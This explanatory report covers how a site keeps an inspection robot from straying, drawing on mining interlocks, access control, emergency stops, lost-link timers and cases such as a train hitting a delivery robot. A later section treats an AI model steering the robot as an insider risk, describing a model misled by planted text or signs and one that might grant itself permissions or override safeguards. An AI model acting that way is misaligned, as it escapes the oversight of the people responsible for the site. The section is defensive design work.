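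A deadline detects a stray robot slowly. A robot that wanders off as soon as it leaves can travel more than two kilometres before its 30 minutes are up. A checkpoint every four minutes cuts this to 288 metres, but a road 30 metres from the gate is still well within reach, so the virtual fence has to keep the robot off the road. The time limits are a backup for when the fence fails because the robot is wrong about its position. They work only if the checkpoints don't rely on the robot's own position estimate. A radio tag reader on each tank would work, but a message from the robot that it has reached tank three would not.

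A permission can expire while the robot is outside, and a careless design would then lock it out. The record above sets separate expiry times for leaving and returning, so the robot cannot leave after 10:15 but can return until 11:00. If it is still outside after 11:00, it stops where it is and someone goes to fetch it.

Strict conditions also block harmless trips. If each of the five conditions holds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold about 90 per cent of the time. With 14 trips a week, the gate refuses more than one a week on average. After a month, somebody may tick "always allow" or prop the gate open. The NSW Resources Regulator warns mines about a related temptation to widen the use of autonomous machines without managing the new risks, which weakens existing controls. A condition that often blocks harmless trips should probably be removed or replaced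 with a question for the supervisor.

Road traffic has a standard for records of this kind. ISO 24311 (ISO, 2024) sets out a common data format for controlled zones, covering the area, access conditions, exemptions and time windows. It also describes the role of a manager who publishes this information. The standard does not cover enforcement, and the yard's record likewise has no effect unless the gate and the robot follow it.

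### Interlocks

The best-established way to link a gate to a robot comes from factories. A typical industrial robot arm stands on a fixed base inside a fence that keeps people out. A switch on the gate stops the arm when the gate opens. Closing the gate does not restart the arm, because the switch can't detect whether anyone is still inside. Someone has to check the enclosure, leave, and press a reset button outside the fence.

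An arm also takes time to stop. If it needs 0.8 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.3 metres in that time, so the gate has to be at least that far beyond the arm's reach. Where space is short, a lock holds the gate shut until the arm is still. People defeat interlocks, for instance by taping a spare magnet to the switch, usually because the devices get in the way of their work.

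Underground mines use a version of this for machines that move. Holmes Safety Association's *Autonomous vehicles Surface and underground* (2023) describes a pair of barriers at every access point to the autonomous area, one for equipment and one for people. Some are hinged gates, and others are light curtains, which are bars on either side of the tunnel that send signals across it. Breaking any barrier shuts down the loader, the machine that scoops up and carries the ore. In an emergency, people are expected to break the barriers so that they can walk out safely.

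A barrier that stops the loader when a person walks in should also stop it when the loader drives out. This is an inference from the description, but a fairly safe one if the loader breaks the signal as it passes. The loader would still need about ten and a half metres beyond the barrier to stop from 20 km/h, assuming half a second of reaction time and a braking rate of 2 m/s².

In the yard, the interlock would halt every robot whenever the gate is open without a live permission. It might have stopped the robot in Perm at the gate someone forgot to close, without needing a map or a position estimate. Its weak point is the exception for the robot that is allowed out. Factories have the same problem with conveyor belts, where a light curtain has to ignore pallets but still react to people. They usually suspend the curtain for a few seconds when a pallet triggers a set of sensors in the right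 order. Someone who walks in beside the pallet during those seconds may get through unnoticed, so the exception has to be short and narrow.

### Who may enter and leave a mine's autonomous zone

The mining industry has written more about access than any other industry with driverless machines. The two texts are the 2015 code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum and ISO 17757, first published as ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). The group that wrote the code held a workshop with the ISO committee in 2014, and the standard acknowledges input from Western Australia. The current edition of ISO 17757, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), passed a review in 2024.

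The 2017 edition defines an access control system as a physical barrier, or a virtual or electronic system, that "monitors, authorizes and controls access, egress and transition" between the zone and other areas. The definition covers both people and equipment, whether entering or leaving, so a truck needs authorisation to drive out, as does a fitter to walk in.

The NSW Resources Regulator lists workplace inspections, repairs and road maintenance among the tasks that bring people into the zone. The Western Australian code recommends restricting certain functions to authorised personnel and separating driverless machines from people where possible. It treats escorting untrained people, and vehicles that the system can't track, as a separate risk to manage. Even an emergency team needs a briefing from a member of the autonomous mining team before it enters, and may need that person to lead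 the way.

Anyone who touches a machine needs to know what it is about to do. The 2017 ISO text recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green one for manual mode. It also requires an approach mode, in which the machine will not move until somebody on board intervenes. A gate permission does not give this protection, because it only allows a person to be in the area.

A mine zone switches from autonomous to manual operation when people need it to themselves. Before a zone switches in either direction, the code calls for a procedure to check the area, clear it and acknowledge the switch. Someone should first record any changes on the ground. In the yard, a technician who wants to repair a tank gauge would request the tank area. The control room would confirm that the robot is home and remove the area from every permission. After the repair, the technician would sign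 out, and someone would check for ladders and open trenches before the robot could use the area again. The code makes it reportable if a machine starts moving while the "all clear" is not in place.

It is less clear who approves a truck's exit. The code calls for controlled entry and exit points and for defined roles and levels of authority, but it does not specify which job includes approving exits, and the ISO definition gives the task to a system. Each mine therefore has to decide this in its own procedures. A truck bound for a workshop outside the zone can leave in manual mode with a driver, who is then in charge at the boundary, or the mine can extend the zone to the workshop. Extending the zone depends on somebody drawing the new boundary correctly, and staff got this wrong with the Australian drill rig in 2018. That rig was meant to move, so a stricter approval process might not have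 caught the error, but walking along the new boundary might have.

Sandvik, a Swedish manufacturer, sells an access control system whose third generation lets machines move between zones without hardware changes, according to the trade outlet Mining Technology. Operators can merge zones or split them to make room for manual work. When someone trips a barrier, the system stops the machines that are an immediate hazard in the nearest zone, and the rest of the fleet keeps working. Each stop therefore interrupts less work, which makes people less tempted to bypass the barrier. But the system has to track which zone each machine is in, which isn't necessary when a barrier stops every machine.

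Global Mining Review's *Sandvik introduces Access Control System for autonomous underground mining* describes another version that lets machines from other manufacturers use the same zone at different times, each under its own control system. The next machine should be allowed in only when a check has confirmed that the zone is empty, because the previous machine may have broken down round a corner and still be there when its time is up.

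### Doors and lifts

Inside a building, a robot usually shares doors and lifts with people. Open-RMF, an open-source framework that grew out of work on hospital robots in Singapore, connects robots from different makers to this equipment. Each door or lift has an adapter, a small program that translates a standard request into the signals that device accepts.

To open a door, the robot's fleet software sends a request that names the requester. The door reports whether it is closed, moving or open, and the robot waits for it to report "open". A supervising program tracks the requests so that the door does not shut on a second robot when the first has finished. A lift request names a session and a destination floor, and can put the lift into a mode reserved for robots. When the robot gets out, it ends the session and people can use the lift again.

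Doors and lifts fail in ways that resemble failures at the yard gate. If a robot breaks down before it releases a door, its claim on the door remains, and the door may stay open unless the claim times out. A robot that breaks down in a lift can put the lift out of service for everyone.

This kind of software coordinates movement. Someone has to build a separate check for whether the robot should be on the other side of the door. Mining divides the work similarly. ISO 23725 (ISO, 2024) defines how a mine's dispatch software and its driverless truck system exchange maps, tasks and truck positions, but it leaves out authentication and authorisation. A dispatch message can direct a truck to a location without proving that the sender had the right to send it there or that the truck had the right to go.

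### Escorts

Some robots may go out only if a person goes with them. In October 2026, Dimensional, a San Francisco startup, offered people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs on test routes through the city. *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) reports that applicants needed no experience with robots. The walks were meant to teach the company's AI to control the robots better, according to *Se buscan paseadores de perros robot; no se necesita experiencia previa* (Hill, 2026).

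Mint's *AI is forcing companies for layoffs, job cuts*, drawing on The New York Times, describes the job of walking a robot. Walks lasted four to six hours along set routes, and the walker steered with a handheld remote or a phone app. Because a robot could overheat or stop, applicants had to be able to handle about 33 pounds (15 kilograms) and, if necessary, carry the machine back to the office.

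Dimensional is building an open-source operating system that lets AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves, control robots. It compared the dogs' performance under human control and under agents. Its founder, Stash Pomichter, concluded that "agents are still very bad at controlling hardware" and that people still had to be involved. Mint gives no figures for the comparison, but Pomichter's conclusion is still fairly credible because his company's business depends on agents getting good at this. *Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026) cites it alongside research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a sign of how much human help such robots can still need.

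An escorted privilege replaces most of the conditions in the yard's permission record with a single requirement that a competent person be beside the robot. The escort notices at once if the robot goes the wrong way, can take over, and can pick it up if it is light enough.

Human escorts are also expensive. The dogs cost about $2,000 each, which is as much as an escort costs for a hundred hours of walking, or some 20 outings. Mint also mentions a robot dog that patrols an apartment complex in Atlanta while a person in the Philippines monitors it. A remote operator is easier to share among several robots, but can't lift one out of a flower bed. Escorts also get bored in the fifth hour, and passers-by can talk them into things, as bystanders at the police tape in Los Angeles seem to have done with a remote operator.

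If the yard used escorts, the technician could carry a radio tag, and the robot would halt when the tag was more than ten metres away. Somebody would eventually hang the tag on the robot to avoid walking with it. A button that the escort has to press every few minutes is harder to cheat, but more annoying.

### Who can change a boundary or give a command

All of these checks assume that only the right people can edit the permissions, redraw the boundary or steer the robot. In May 2026, a security researcher showed how badly that can fail in a consumer product. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI incidents, covers the case in OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers*. Andreas Makris took control of Yarbo mowers from Germany and nearly ran one over an editor of The Verge, a technology magazine, in the United States. Makris could also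 reach the mowers' cameras, their locations and the passwords of their owners' Wi-Fi networks. (The database entry is AI-generated and disagrees with itself on whether the person lying in the mower's path was the editor or the researcher.)

For containment, remote control is the worst of these. A mower's boundary limits what its own software will do, so an outsider who can steer the machine directly may be able to drive it across the line. Stolen data can also help an outsider. The camera and location can show when nobody is around to notice, and a Wi-Fi password can give access to other devices on the robot's network, which in the example yard might include the gate controller. The robot and gate should therefore be on separate networks, with only the request and the reply passing between them.

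Several defences would limit these consequences. Each machine should have its own credentials, so that one leaked password does not give access to the whole fleet. Remote steering should require the owner's consent each time, and the machine should show that someone is steering it. Above all, the boundary limit should be in a part of the robot that remote commands can't switch off, so that a stranger with full control of the steering still can't drive it off the lawn. Fixes to the mower's software also have to be installed on each machine, whereas a manufacturer can fix a fault on its own servers for every customer at once.

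Employees need limits as well, mostly because they make mistakes. The Western Australian code recommends controls that stop unauthorised changes to settings, an approval process for authorised changes, a log of every change to the control system, and periodic reviews to confirm that nothing has changed without permission. For the yard, it would be sensible to separate the rights to send the robot on a task, approve its exit and redraw the boundary, which small sites often give to one login. That way, the person who wants a trip done today doesn't also decide whether the boundary can move.

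### When the robot's software is the insider

The robot may run on an AI model that decides what to do next. In an essay posted on X on 10 October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as they would treat insiders, people with legitimate access who might do damage. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, an article for The Next Web, quotes the essay's attitude as "Trust the model the least".

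Engineers can often trace a conventional program's faults to particular lines of code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data or to particular numbers inside the model. Companies still give models access to sensitive data and let them take important actions. Financial Express' *Insider risks* quotes Nadella's reason for comparing models to insider risks, which does not depend on malice. He says any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* reports his conclusion that companies should separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it.

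NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists the seven principles in the essay, several of which apply directly to a gate. A model should not be able to give itself permissions or override the safeguards around it, so the permission record has to be stored where the robot can't change it. Every meaningful action should leave evidence that is hard to tamper with, so the log should come from the gate's beams and latch. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, which is harder when the robot is on the far side of the gate.

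Nadella was writing about software inside companies, and the analogy with an insider has limits. The threat of losing a job or going to prison helps deter an employee from abusing a badge, but it doesn't deter a model. This strengthens the practical advice, because checks on a model have to prevent abuse without help from sanctions. Microsoft also sells AI models and the infrastructure around them, so a call for more controls is not against its interests, but that doesn't weaken the advice.

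Nadella's call for a separate model or an independent mechanism to help verify high-impact actions fits a gate less well than the other principles. Two models can miss the same problem, and NDTV Profit notes that using different ones can't remove every risk. Deciding whether a robot may pass a gate is also simple enough not to need a second model. The controller has to compare a key, a time, a task and a few conditions with a list, and ordinary code does that the same way every time.

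A robot controlled by a language model can be misled by text in a message or on a sign in front of its camera, so the permission to pass a gate must be checked outside the model. The model can request an exit, but the reason it gives should not affect the decision. If the inspection robot is misled into heading for the tanks at 3 a.m., the controller finds no record for that hour and keeps the gate shut. The same robot would get through at 10:05 with a valid record.

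## What stops a robot that is already outside?

A gate controller can keep a robot in, but it can do little to stop one that has already reached the road. By then the robot has to stop itself, or somebody has to stop it from the control room or by hand.

Detailed accounts of people stopping a stray robot are rare. Most of the evidence concerns delivery robots, mine trucks and humanoids that were roughly where their owners wanted them but failed to stop or stopped in a bad place. A stray robot has the same kinds of brakes and radio, and the people around it probably know even less about how it works.

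### Four ways to respond

| Response | What it needs | Where it suits | Where it adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Working brakes | A yard, a wide pavement | A traffic lane, a railway crossing |
| Go back | A correct position, a clear route, a way in | A lost radio link with good positioning | A road that the robot has to cross again |
| Cut power (a drone lands or drops) | Brakes that hold without electricity, or empty ground below | Software that ignores commands | Slopes, crowds, robots that balance |
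| Wait for a person | A link and an operator with a view of the scene | Slow problems | Anything that unfolds in seconds |

Stopping in place is the simplest response, because the robot doesn't have to know where it is or plan a route. Going back is common for drones, many of which fly to their take-off point when they lose radio contact. It is harder for a ground robot, which has more obstacles in its way. If the inspection robot left the yard because its position estimate was wrong, it will use the same estimate to return, and may drive into the fence five metres to the left of the gate. Even a robot that finds the gate may not get in, because it left without a permission and so has no permission to return.

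Cutting power is the last resort when software no longer responds. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once, while a category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and then removes power. On a wheeled robot, both are safe only if the brakes hold without electricity. Some do, because springs press them on and a current holds them off. If the brakes need a current to grip, the robot rolls. On a 5 per cent slope with ordinary rolling resistance, it would reach about 3 metres per second in ten seconds, more than twice its driving speed.

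Robots that balance are even harder to stop safely. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A flight termination system deliberately brings a drone down, but it too can fail.

A robot that waits for a person depends on how well that person can see the scene. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes a Coco robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. The company said that muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to get round a post by driving through the shelter. Remote drivers of full-sized cars make mistakes too. After a remotely driven taxi crashed in Estonia, its operator, Bliq, blamed human error and said the vehicle had worked normally, according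 to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*.

### Fifteen minutes on a railway crossing

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco delivery robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami. A passenger train hit it and tore it apart, FOX Business' *SEE IT* (2026) reports. The man who filmed the robot said it had been there for roughly 15 minutes by then. Nobody was hurt, according to news reports summarised in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026).

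Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. The company's robots crossed those tracks several times a day, so this was not an unauthorised exit. But designers usually choose standing still as a robot's safe state, and standing still on the tracks was dangerous.

Coco also said that human safety pilots monitor its robots in real time. If a pilot was monitoring this one, they may have known about it for most of the 15 minutes, but a pilot can't steer a robot whose hardware has failed. In its statement, Coco did not say whether a pilot noticed or whether anyone called the railway.

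The witness quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) said that an Uber Eats courier had called the robot's owner to report its location, and that the train arrived within minutes. The owner was a natural choice, but only the railway could stop the train. American level crossings have a sign with the railway's emergency number. A passenger train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 400 metres to stop, so a driver who first sees a knee-high robot in the headlights can do very little. A call to the railway ten minutes earlier might well have given it time to stop the train.

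Patronis (2026), a congressman from Florida, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, about a collision between a train and a delivery robot. He imagined a far more severe collision than one with a small robot, and asked whether the accident had to be reported and whether the board was studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings. Two days later, the board's plans were still unclear. Lassen (2026), in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*, wrote that the magazine *Trains* had asked the board whether it was investigating.

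Software can keep a robot from choosing to stop on a crossing or in a traffic lane, though it can't prevent every stall. A map can mark these as areas the robot should clear before halting. A ten-metre crossing takes about eight seconds at 1.2 metres per second, a short delay for most kinds of stop. The robot can also check its battery, motors and radio link before it starts to cross. Neither measure would help if a motor failed halfway across a railway crossing, so the robot's owner also needs the railway's phone number and someone on duty to call it.

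### Stopping when the connection drops

Many robots halt by themselves when they lose contact with the control room, usually using a timer on the robot. The control room sends a short message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the robot brakes, so it stops even when a stop command cannot reach it.

Suppose the control room sends one heartbeat a second and the inspection robot brakes after three seconds of silence. At 1.2 metres per second, it travels 3.6 metres before it starts to brake. With a limit of 30 seconds it would travel 36 metres, far enough to reach the road. But a short limit causes needless stops. If one heartbeat in a hundred goes missing at random, a robot that stops after two misses in a row will do so eight or nine times a day, and one that waits for three will stop about once in twelve days. Real losses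 come in clusters, for example behind a steel tank, so the robot would stop more often than this, usually in the same spot.

The timer doesn't detect exits, so a robot that strays with a good signal keeps receiving heartbeats and keeps driving. The yard could fix this by letting the gate controller block the heartbeat. If something breaks the light beams in the gateway without a live permission, the controller cuts off the heartbeat to every robot, and the one outside stops a few metres beyond the gate.

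The timer doesn't replace the supervisor's remote stop under the EU's machinery regulation. A remote stop needs a working link and somebody who has noticed the problem. The timer stops the robot when the link is broken, so a robot that may end up outside should have both a timer and a remote stop.

On heavy machines a sudden stop brings its own risk, as the lane breaches at the Australian iron ore mine showed.

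### Trucks that started again

A lost connection also led to a near miss in Western Australia, which the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, described in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021). A trailer that provided wireless coverage for a mine's driverless haul trucks failed. Two trucks stopped, as the protocol required, and the mine sent two operators to board them and recover them manually.

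These two driverless trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system had projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles that held the trucks back. People on site mistakenly believed that every driverless truck in the area, including these two, had lost contact and could not resume, so staff began to deactivate the vehicles there.

The operators were moving to board the trucks when somebody deactivated the last silent vehicle, which removed the bubble. Each truck resumed its last command, sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

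The trucks were in exception mode, a pause that ends when its cause goes away. A suspended truck would have been safe to approach. The operators did not check the lights on the trucks that showed the mode, and WorkSafe WA suspects that earlier communication problems had made people less alert to the hazard. It also criticises the network's limited backup and staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls. The trucks did not detect a person about to climb aboard. The horn was the one safeguard that clearly worked, and it gave the operators only a moment's notice.

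*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes a similar incident at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. When communications failed on the autonomous circuit, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and got out of the cab. The link came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a driverless Caterpillar truck already in position for loading began to reverse. It hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom away, damaging a hydraulic cylinder but injuring nobody.

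Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said that the equipment had no defects. The mining union's safety representative, Jason Hill, called the accident a failure of safety systems after a communications failure and a reset. Both can be right, and if the truck worked as its makers intended, the mine has to change how machines restart, because repairs won't prevent another accident. The inspectorate therefore told senior managers to review procedures for restarting machines after communications outages.

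Restarting can be as dangerous as stopping, and in these two cases it was clearly worse. People keep their distance from a moving truck but walk up to a stopped one, often because it has stopped, and it then acts on a command from before they arrived. Closing the gate on a factory robot does not restart the arm, but the trucks had no equivalent safeguard, so they could start moving when a signal returned or a bubble was removed.

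The obvious remedy is a stop that lasts until a person has checked the area and sent a new command. But a mine whose network drops out several times a day would lose production at each check, and staff would soon look for shortcuts. A compromise would let a machine resume by itself after a very short outage and leave the decision to a person after a longer one. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers eight metres in five seconds, so a five-second limit is reasonable only if the machine's sensors can confirm that nobody is within at least eight metres.

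The inspection robot should never resume by itself outside the yard. Its last command, or the position estimate behind it, may have caused it to leave. If it stops on the verge and the link returns as a technician bends down to lift it, the robot could set off towards the road again.

### A switch that strangers can find

A remote stop is little use to the people standing next to a robot. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) describes a humanoid that greets and entertains customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. During a dance in early 2026, it knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app, and two more joined in. All three had to duck to avoid its hands, but the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

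ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that employees blamed a colleague who had accidentally selected a livelier dance. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes the company as saying that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that staff had moved it closer to a table at a guest's request. The accounts are compatible, since a wild dance does little harm in an open space. If nothing had malfunctioned, the robot's software had no fault to react to, so only a person could have ended the dance early.

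In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran argued that switching a robot off must be obvious, immediate and practised, and must not depend on an app on one employee's phone. Boran admits that the robot may have had an emergency stop, but if it did, three people wrestling with the machine failed to use it, which in practice is nearly as bad as not having one.

In August 2026 a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that its remote-control link had apparently failed and that several engineers struggled to power it down. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, also reports that the remote failed before the legs stopped responding. The reports rely on social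 media videos. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the movements to a technical fault but cites no explanation from the manufacturer.

If the link did fail, a timer should have stopped the limbs within seconds. Perhaps the robot had no timer, or its balancing software kept trying to get it back on its feet. Either way, the engineers had no quick alternative to the remote. Handheld controls can also be knocked away. In a test in China in September, a humanoid that was supposed to copy human movements kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test*, 2026).

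Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the field lacked even an "easy big red button" to stop a robot, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. Such a button is hard to design for a two-legged robot because the robot falls when it is stopped. ISO is preparing a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, which it lists as a committee draft. The draft covers industrial sites, so it would not apply to a restaurant.

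Four-legged robots can have an emergency stop button, though not always in a convenient place. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for its RBQ robot, shows the button on the robot's rear. The manual recommends allowing up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground and more on slopes. A trained user can learn both facts, but a cyclist who meets the robot on a public road has to guess, and may look for the button at the front, which is the worst place to stand.

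A large red button on each side, with a label and a phone number, would be better for the inspection robot. Emergency stop buttons normally lock when pressed until someone twists or pulls them out, so a returning radio signal can't restart the motors. The button should also alert the control room. It should cut power only to the motors, because a robot stopped in the dark still needs its lights and radio.

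Teenagers will press a public stop button as a prank, and a thief can use it too. For a slow robot with a technician nearby, each prank means one short trip. A delivery company with thousands of robots would have to make such trips far more often. It may reasonably prefer a button that stops the robot for a minute while an operator looks through the camera, which would still have ended the dance in Cupertino.

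### Moving off after a collision

A robot that stays where it stopped can block a road, but one that moves away can look as if it is fleeing. On a Monday evening in October 2026, a delivery robot and a city bus collided at a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn. The transport company, TLT, said that the robot had entered the crossing on a red light and that the driver had braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and TLT said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The bus pushed the robot along the road, and the robot drove off before the police came. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said it had "fled, if you can put it that way".

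Starship Technologies, which runs the robot, gives a different account in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot contacted the company's office after the collision and the team there moved it to the kerb. It waited at the scene for about ten minutes. The bus had left too, because no passenger asked for an ambulance and the driver and TLT's control centre agreed to continue the route. Starship saw no police or rescue vehicles and considered the matter settled.

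The accounts agree on most of the facts. Getting out of the traffic lane was sensible, and in Miami it would have saved the robot. Leaving the kerb afterwards is harder to defend. Estonian rules require the operator to make sure the robot stops and poses no further danger, and to notify the emergency services if the operator can recognise, for example through a camera, that somebody is hurt. But it is hard to see passengers lying on the floor of a bus from a small robot at the kerb. Aaviksoo said that the company can't watch its several thousand robots constantly, so the office had to judge the scene from what it could gather after the robot called.

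After an earlier collision in Tallinn, by contrast, a company representative came to the scene and watched the camera footage. A delivery robot had driven into the wheel of a turning bus in April 2020, according to the bus driver's account of the incident to the Estonian news site Rus.Postimees. The scratched robot then continued its trip. A visit is slow and expensive, but it lets the representative talk to the driver. A loudspeaker and a microphone on the robot would partly do the same for much less money. So would a rule that the robot stays at the kerb until the operator has spoken to somebody involved in the collision.

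### Finding the robot and fetching it

If the inspection robot leaves through an open gate and the beams in the gateway detect it, the gate controller blocks the heartbeat. With a three-second timeout and a braking rate of 1 m/s², the robot stops at most about 4.3 metres past the beams, well short of the road. This requires an onboard timer and brakes that grip without battery power. If the robot leaves through a hole in the fence instead, the beams don't detect it, and it keeps going until somebody notices.

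Somebody then has to find the robot. Its own position estimate is unreliable if an error in that estimate let it out, so it should carry a separate tracker with its own receiver, radio and battery. Without a tracker, the search area grows with the square of the time since the last reliable position. After one minute, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second can be anywhere within 72 metres, an area of about 1.6 hectares. After ten minutes, the area is about 163 hectares. Roads and walls make the real search area smaller, but it still grows quickly.

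The main battery also has to keep powering the robot after it stops. If 100 watt-hours remain and the lights, radio and computer draw 20 watts, the robot stays visible and in contact for five hours. A robot that drives until its battery is empty can't power its lights, and the Promobot in Perm reportedly ran out of power in the road.

The control room should name one technician per shift to fetch robots, and give them a van, a ramp and a way to release the robot's brakes. If the robot is on a traffic lane or a railway crossing, the first call goes to whoever can stop the traffic. The technician presses the red button before touching anything else, even if the robot looks dead, because the trucks in Western Australia also looked as if they couldn't move. The robot then goes back in the van, and the button stays pressed until somebody has worked out how the robot got out.

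## What can a drone or a fixed camera add?

A camera that covers the fence can detect a robot leaving through a hole, which the light beams in the gateway would miss. It works even when the robot's position estimate is wrong, as long as a person or program examines the picture in time.

At the inspection robot's yard, a camera could do three jobs. It could detect an exit that other sensors missed, check an alarm from another sensor, or record footage for a later investigation into how the robot got out. Detection is the hardest, because the camera has to cover the right place at the right moment and someone has to react. Checking an alarm takes one clear view soon after it goes off. Recording needs only storage and an accurate clock, so nobody has to watch the camera.

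Recordings have helped to explain what happened to robots on the street. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* describes two attacks on pavement-survey robots in Hollister, California. Surveillance footage showed a cyclist stopping to knock one over, and a second robot filmed the suspect in the other attack. Similar footage of the charging dock in Davis would probably have shown whether the missing mower drove off or someone carried it away.

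### Four ways to get a picture

| | Coverage | Delay in seeing an exit | Weather | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera at the gate | The gateway, all the time | Seconds, if a person or software is watching | Fog, glare and a dirty lens spoil the picture | Mains |
| Drone on patrol | The whole area, one part at a time | On average, half the interval between looks | Rain, ice and strong wind can ground it | Often 20 to 40 minutes per battery |
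| Drone launched by an alarm | Wherever the alarm sends it | About a minute after the alarm; without an alarm, it sees nothing | Same as a patrol drone | One short flight per alarm |
| Tethered drone | Everything visible from one point | Seconds, if a person or software is watching | Strong wind and lightning can ground it | Through the cable |

A fixed camera suits the gate, but distance and obstacles limit what it can show. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a robot one metre long covers about 22 pixels at 50 metres and only five or six at 200 metres. Sites with large buildings, vehicles and crates may need tens of cameras and motion sensors to cover the blind spots, according to *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards* (Delshad Sisi and Linke, 2025), a study for Caltrans, California's transport department.

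A site may already have cameras that can help. When the South Korean company Woowa Brothers started delivering meals by robot at a housing complex in Suwon, it used the complex's own video surveillance to control the robots in real time, according to its *Baemin Introduces an Outdoor Delivery Robot* (2020).

If a drone launched by an alarm needs 40 seconds to take off and 20 to reach the gate, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second may already be 90 metres away. From a height of 60 metres, the camera described above sees a patch of ground about 69 by 39 metres, so searching everywhere within 90 metres of the gate takes about ten pictures. If the gate controller has already stopped the robot just outside, the drone only has to confirm where it is. Asylon Robotics, an American security company, sells a drone that takes off in response to alarms and sends back ordinary and thermal video.

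A tethered drone hovers over one spot and draws power through its cable, which also limits how far it can stray. Its height helps it see behind obstacles. A drone 50 metres up and 100 metres from a 10-metre-high tank cannot see the 25 metres of ground directly behind the tank, but a camera on a six-metre pole would see none of the ground behind it.

### What a patrol misses

Suppose an untethered drone takes off every 20 minutes, looks over the yard and its surroundings for a moment, and lands. A robot that leaves at a random time and comes back after four minutes is outside during one of these looks only one time in five:

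4 minutes ÷ 20 minutes = 0.2

If the robot stays out, the next look comes within 20 minutes, and after 10 minutes on average. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 900 metres in 10 minutes and 1.8 kilometres in 20.

That speed is realistic for a delivery robot. Cho (2025), in *No dilly-dallying here*, gives it as the top speed of Dilly, the robot that Woowa Brothers put on the pavements of Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025. The company's newer model reaches 15 km/h, according to The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026), which would take it 2.5 kilometres in the same 10 minutes. (The company got the robot's weight under 100 kilograms, because Korean certification limits heavier robots to 10 km/h.)

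More frequent flights help only up to a point. A drone that looked every four minutes would catch every four-minute excursion and cut the average delay to two minutes, in which the robot travels 180 metres. But if the road is 30 metres beyond the gate, the robot reaches it in 20 seconds. To always detect the robot in time, the drone would have to look every 20 seconds, and at that rate a fixed camera is much cheaper.

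Real patrols are also less regular than planned. In Delshad Sisi and Linke's trial, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots patrolled a Caltrans vehicle yard in San Bernardino for six months in 2024. They carried cameras from Asylon, which calls the robots DroneDogs. Asylon had said that two robots could take turns without significant interruption, but the averages in the patrol log imply that for about a third of the recorded time, neither robot was out. On weeknights there were about 11 gaps a night, averaging 17.6 minutes, and some lasted for hours.

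Asylon explained that its operators paused patrols when it rained. Delshad Sisi and Linke concluded that weather and technical faults could not account for all the long gaps and that human error was partly to blame. Two power cuts also stopped the patrols, for 80 and 56 hours. The robots' kennels can't open without electricity, so during each cut one robot was stuck inside and the other was stranded in the yard. Battery life was a smaller problem, since a half-hour patrol used 31 per cent of the charge on average.

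Uneven gaps between looks lengthen the average delay even when the number of looks stays the same. If the gaps alternate between 10 and 30 minutes, the average gap is still 20 minutes, but the robot is three times as likely to leave during a long gap as a short one. The average delay rises from 10 minutes to 12.5.

### One real alarm in 366

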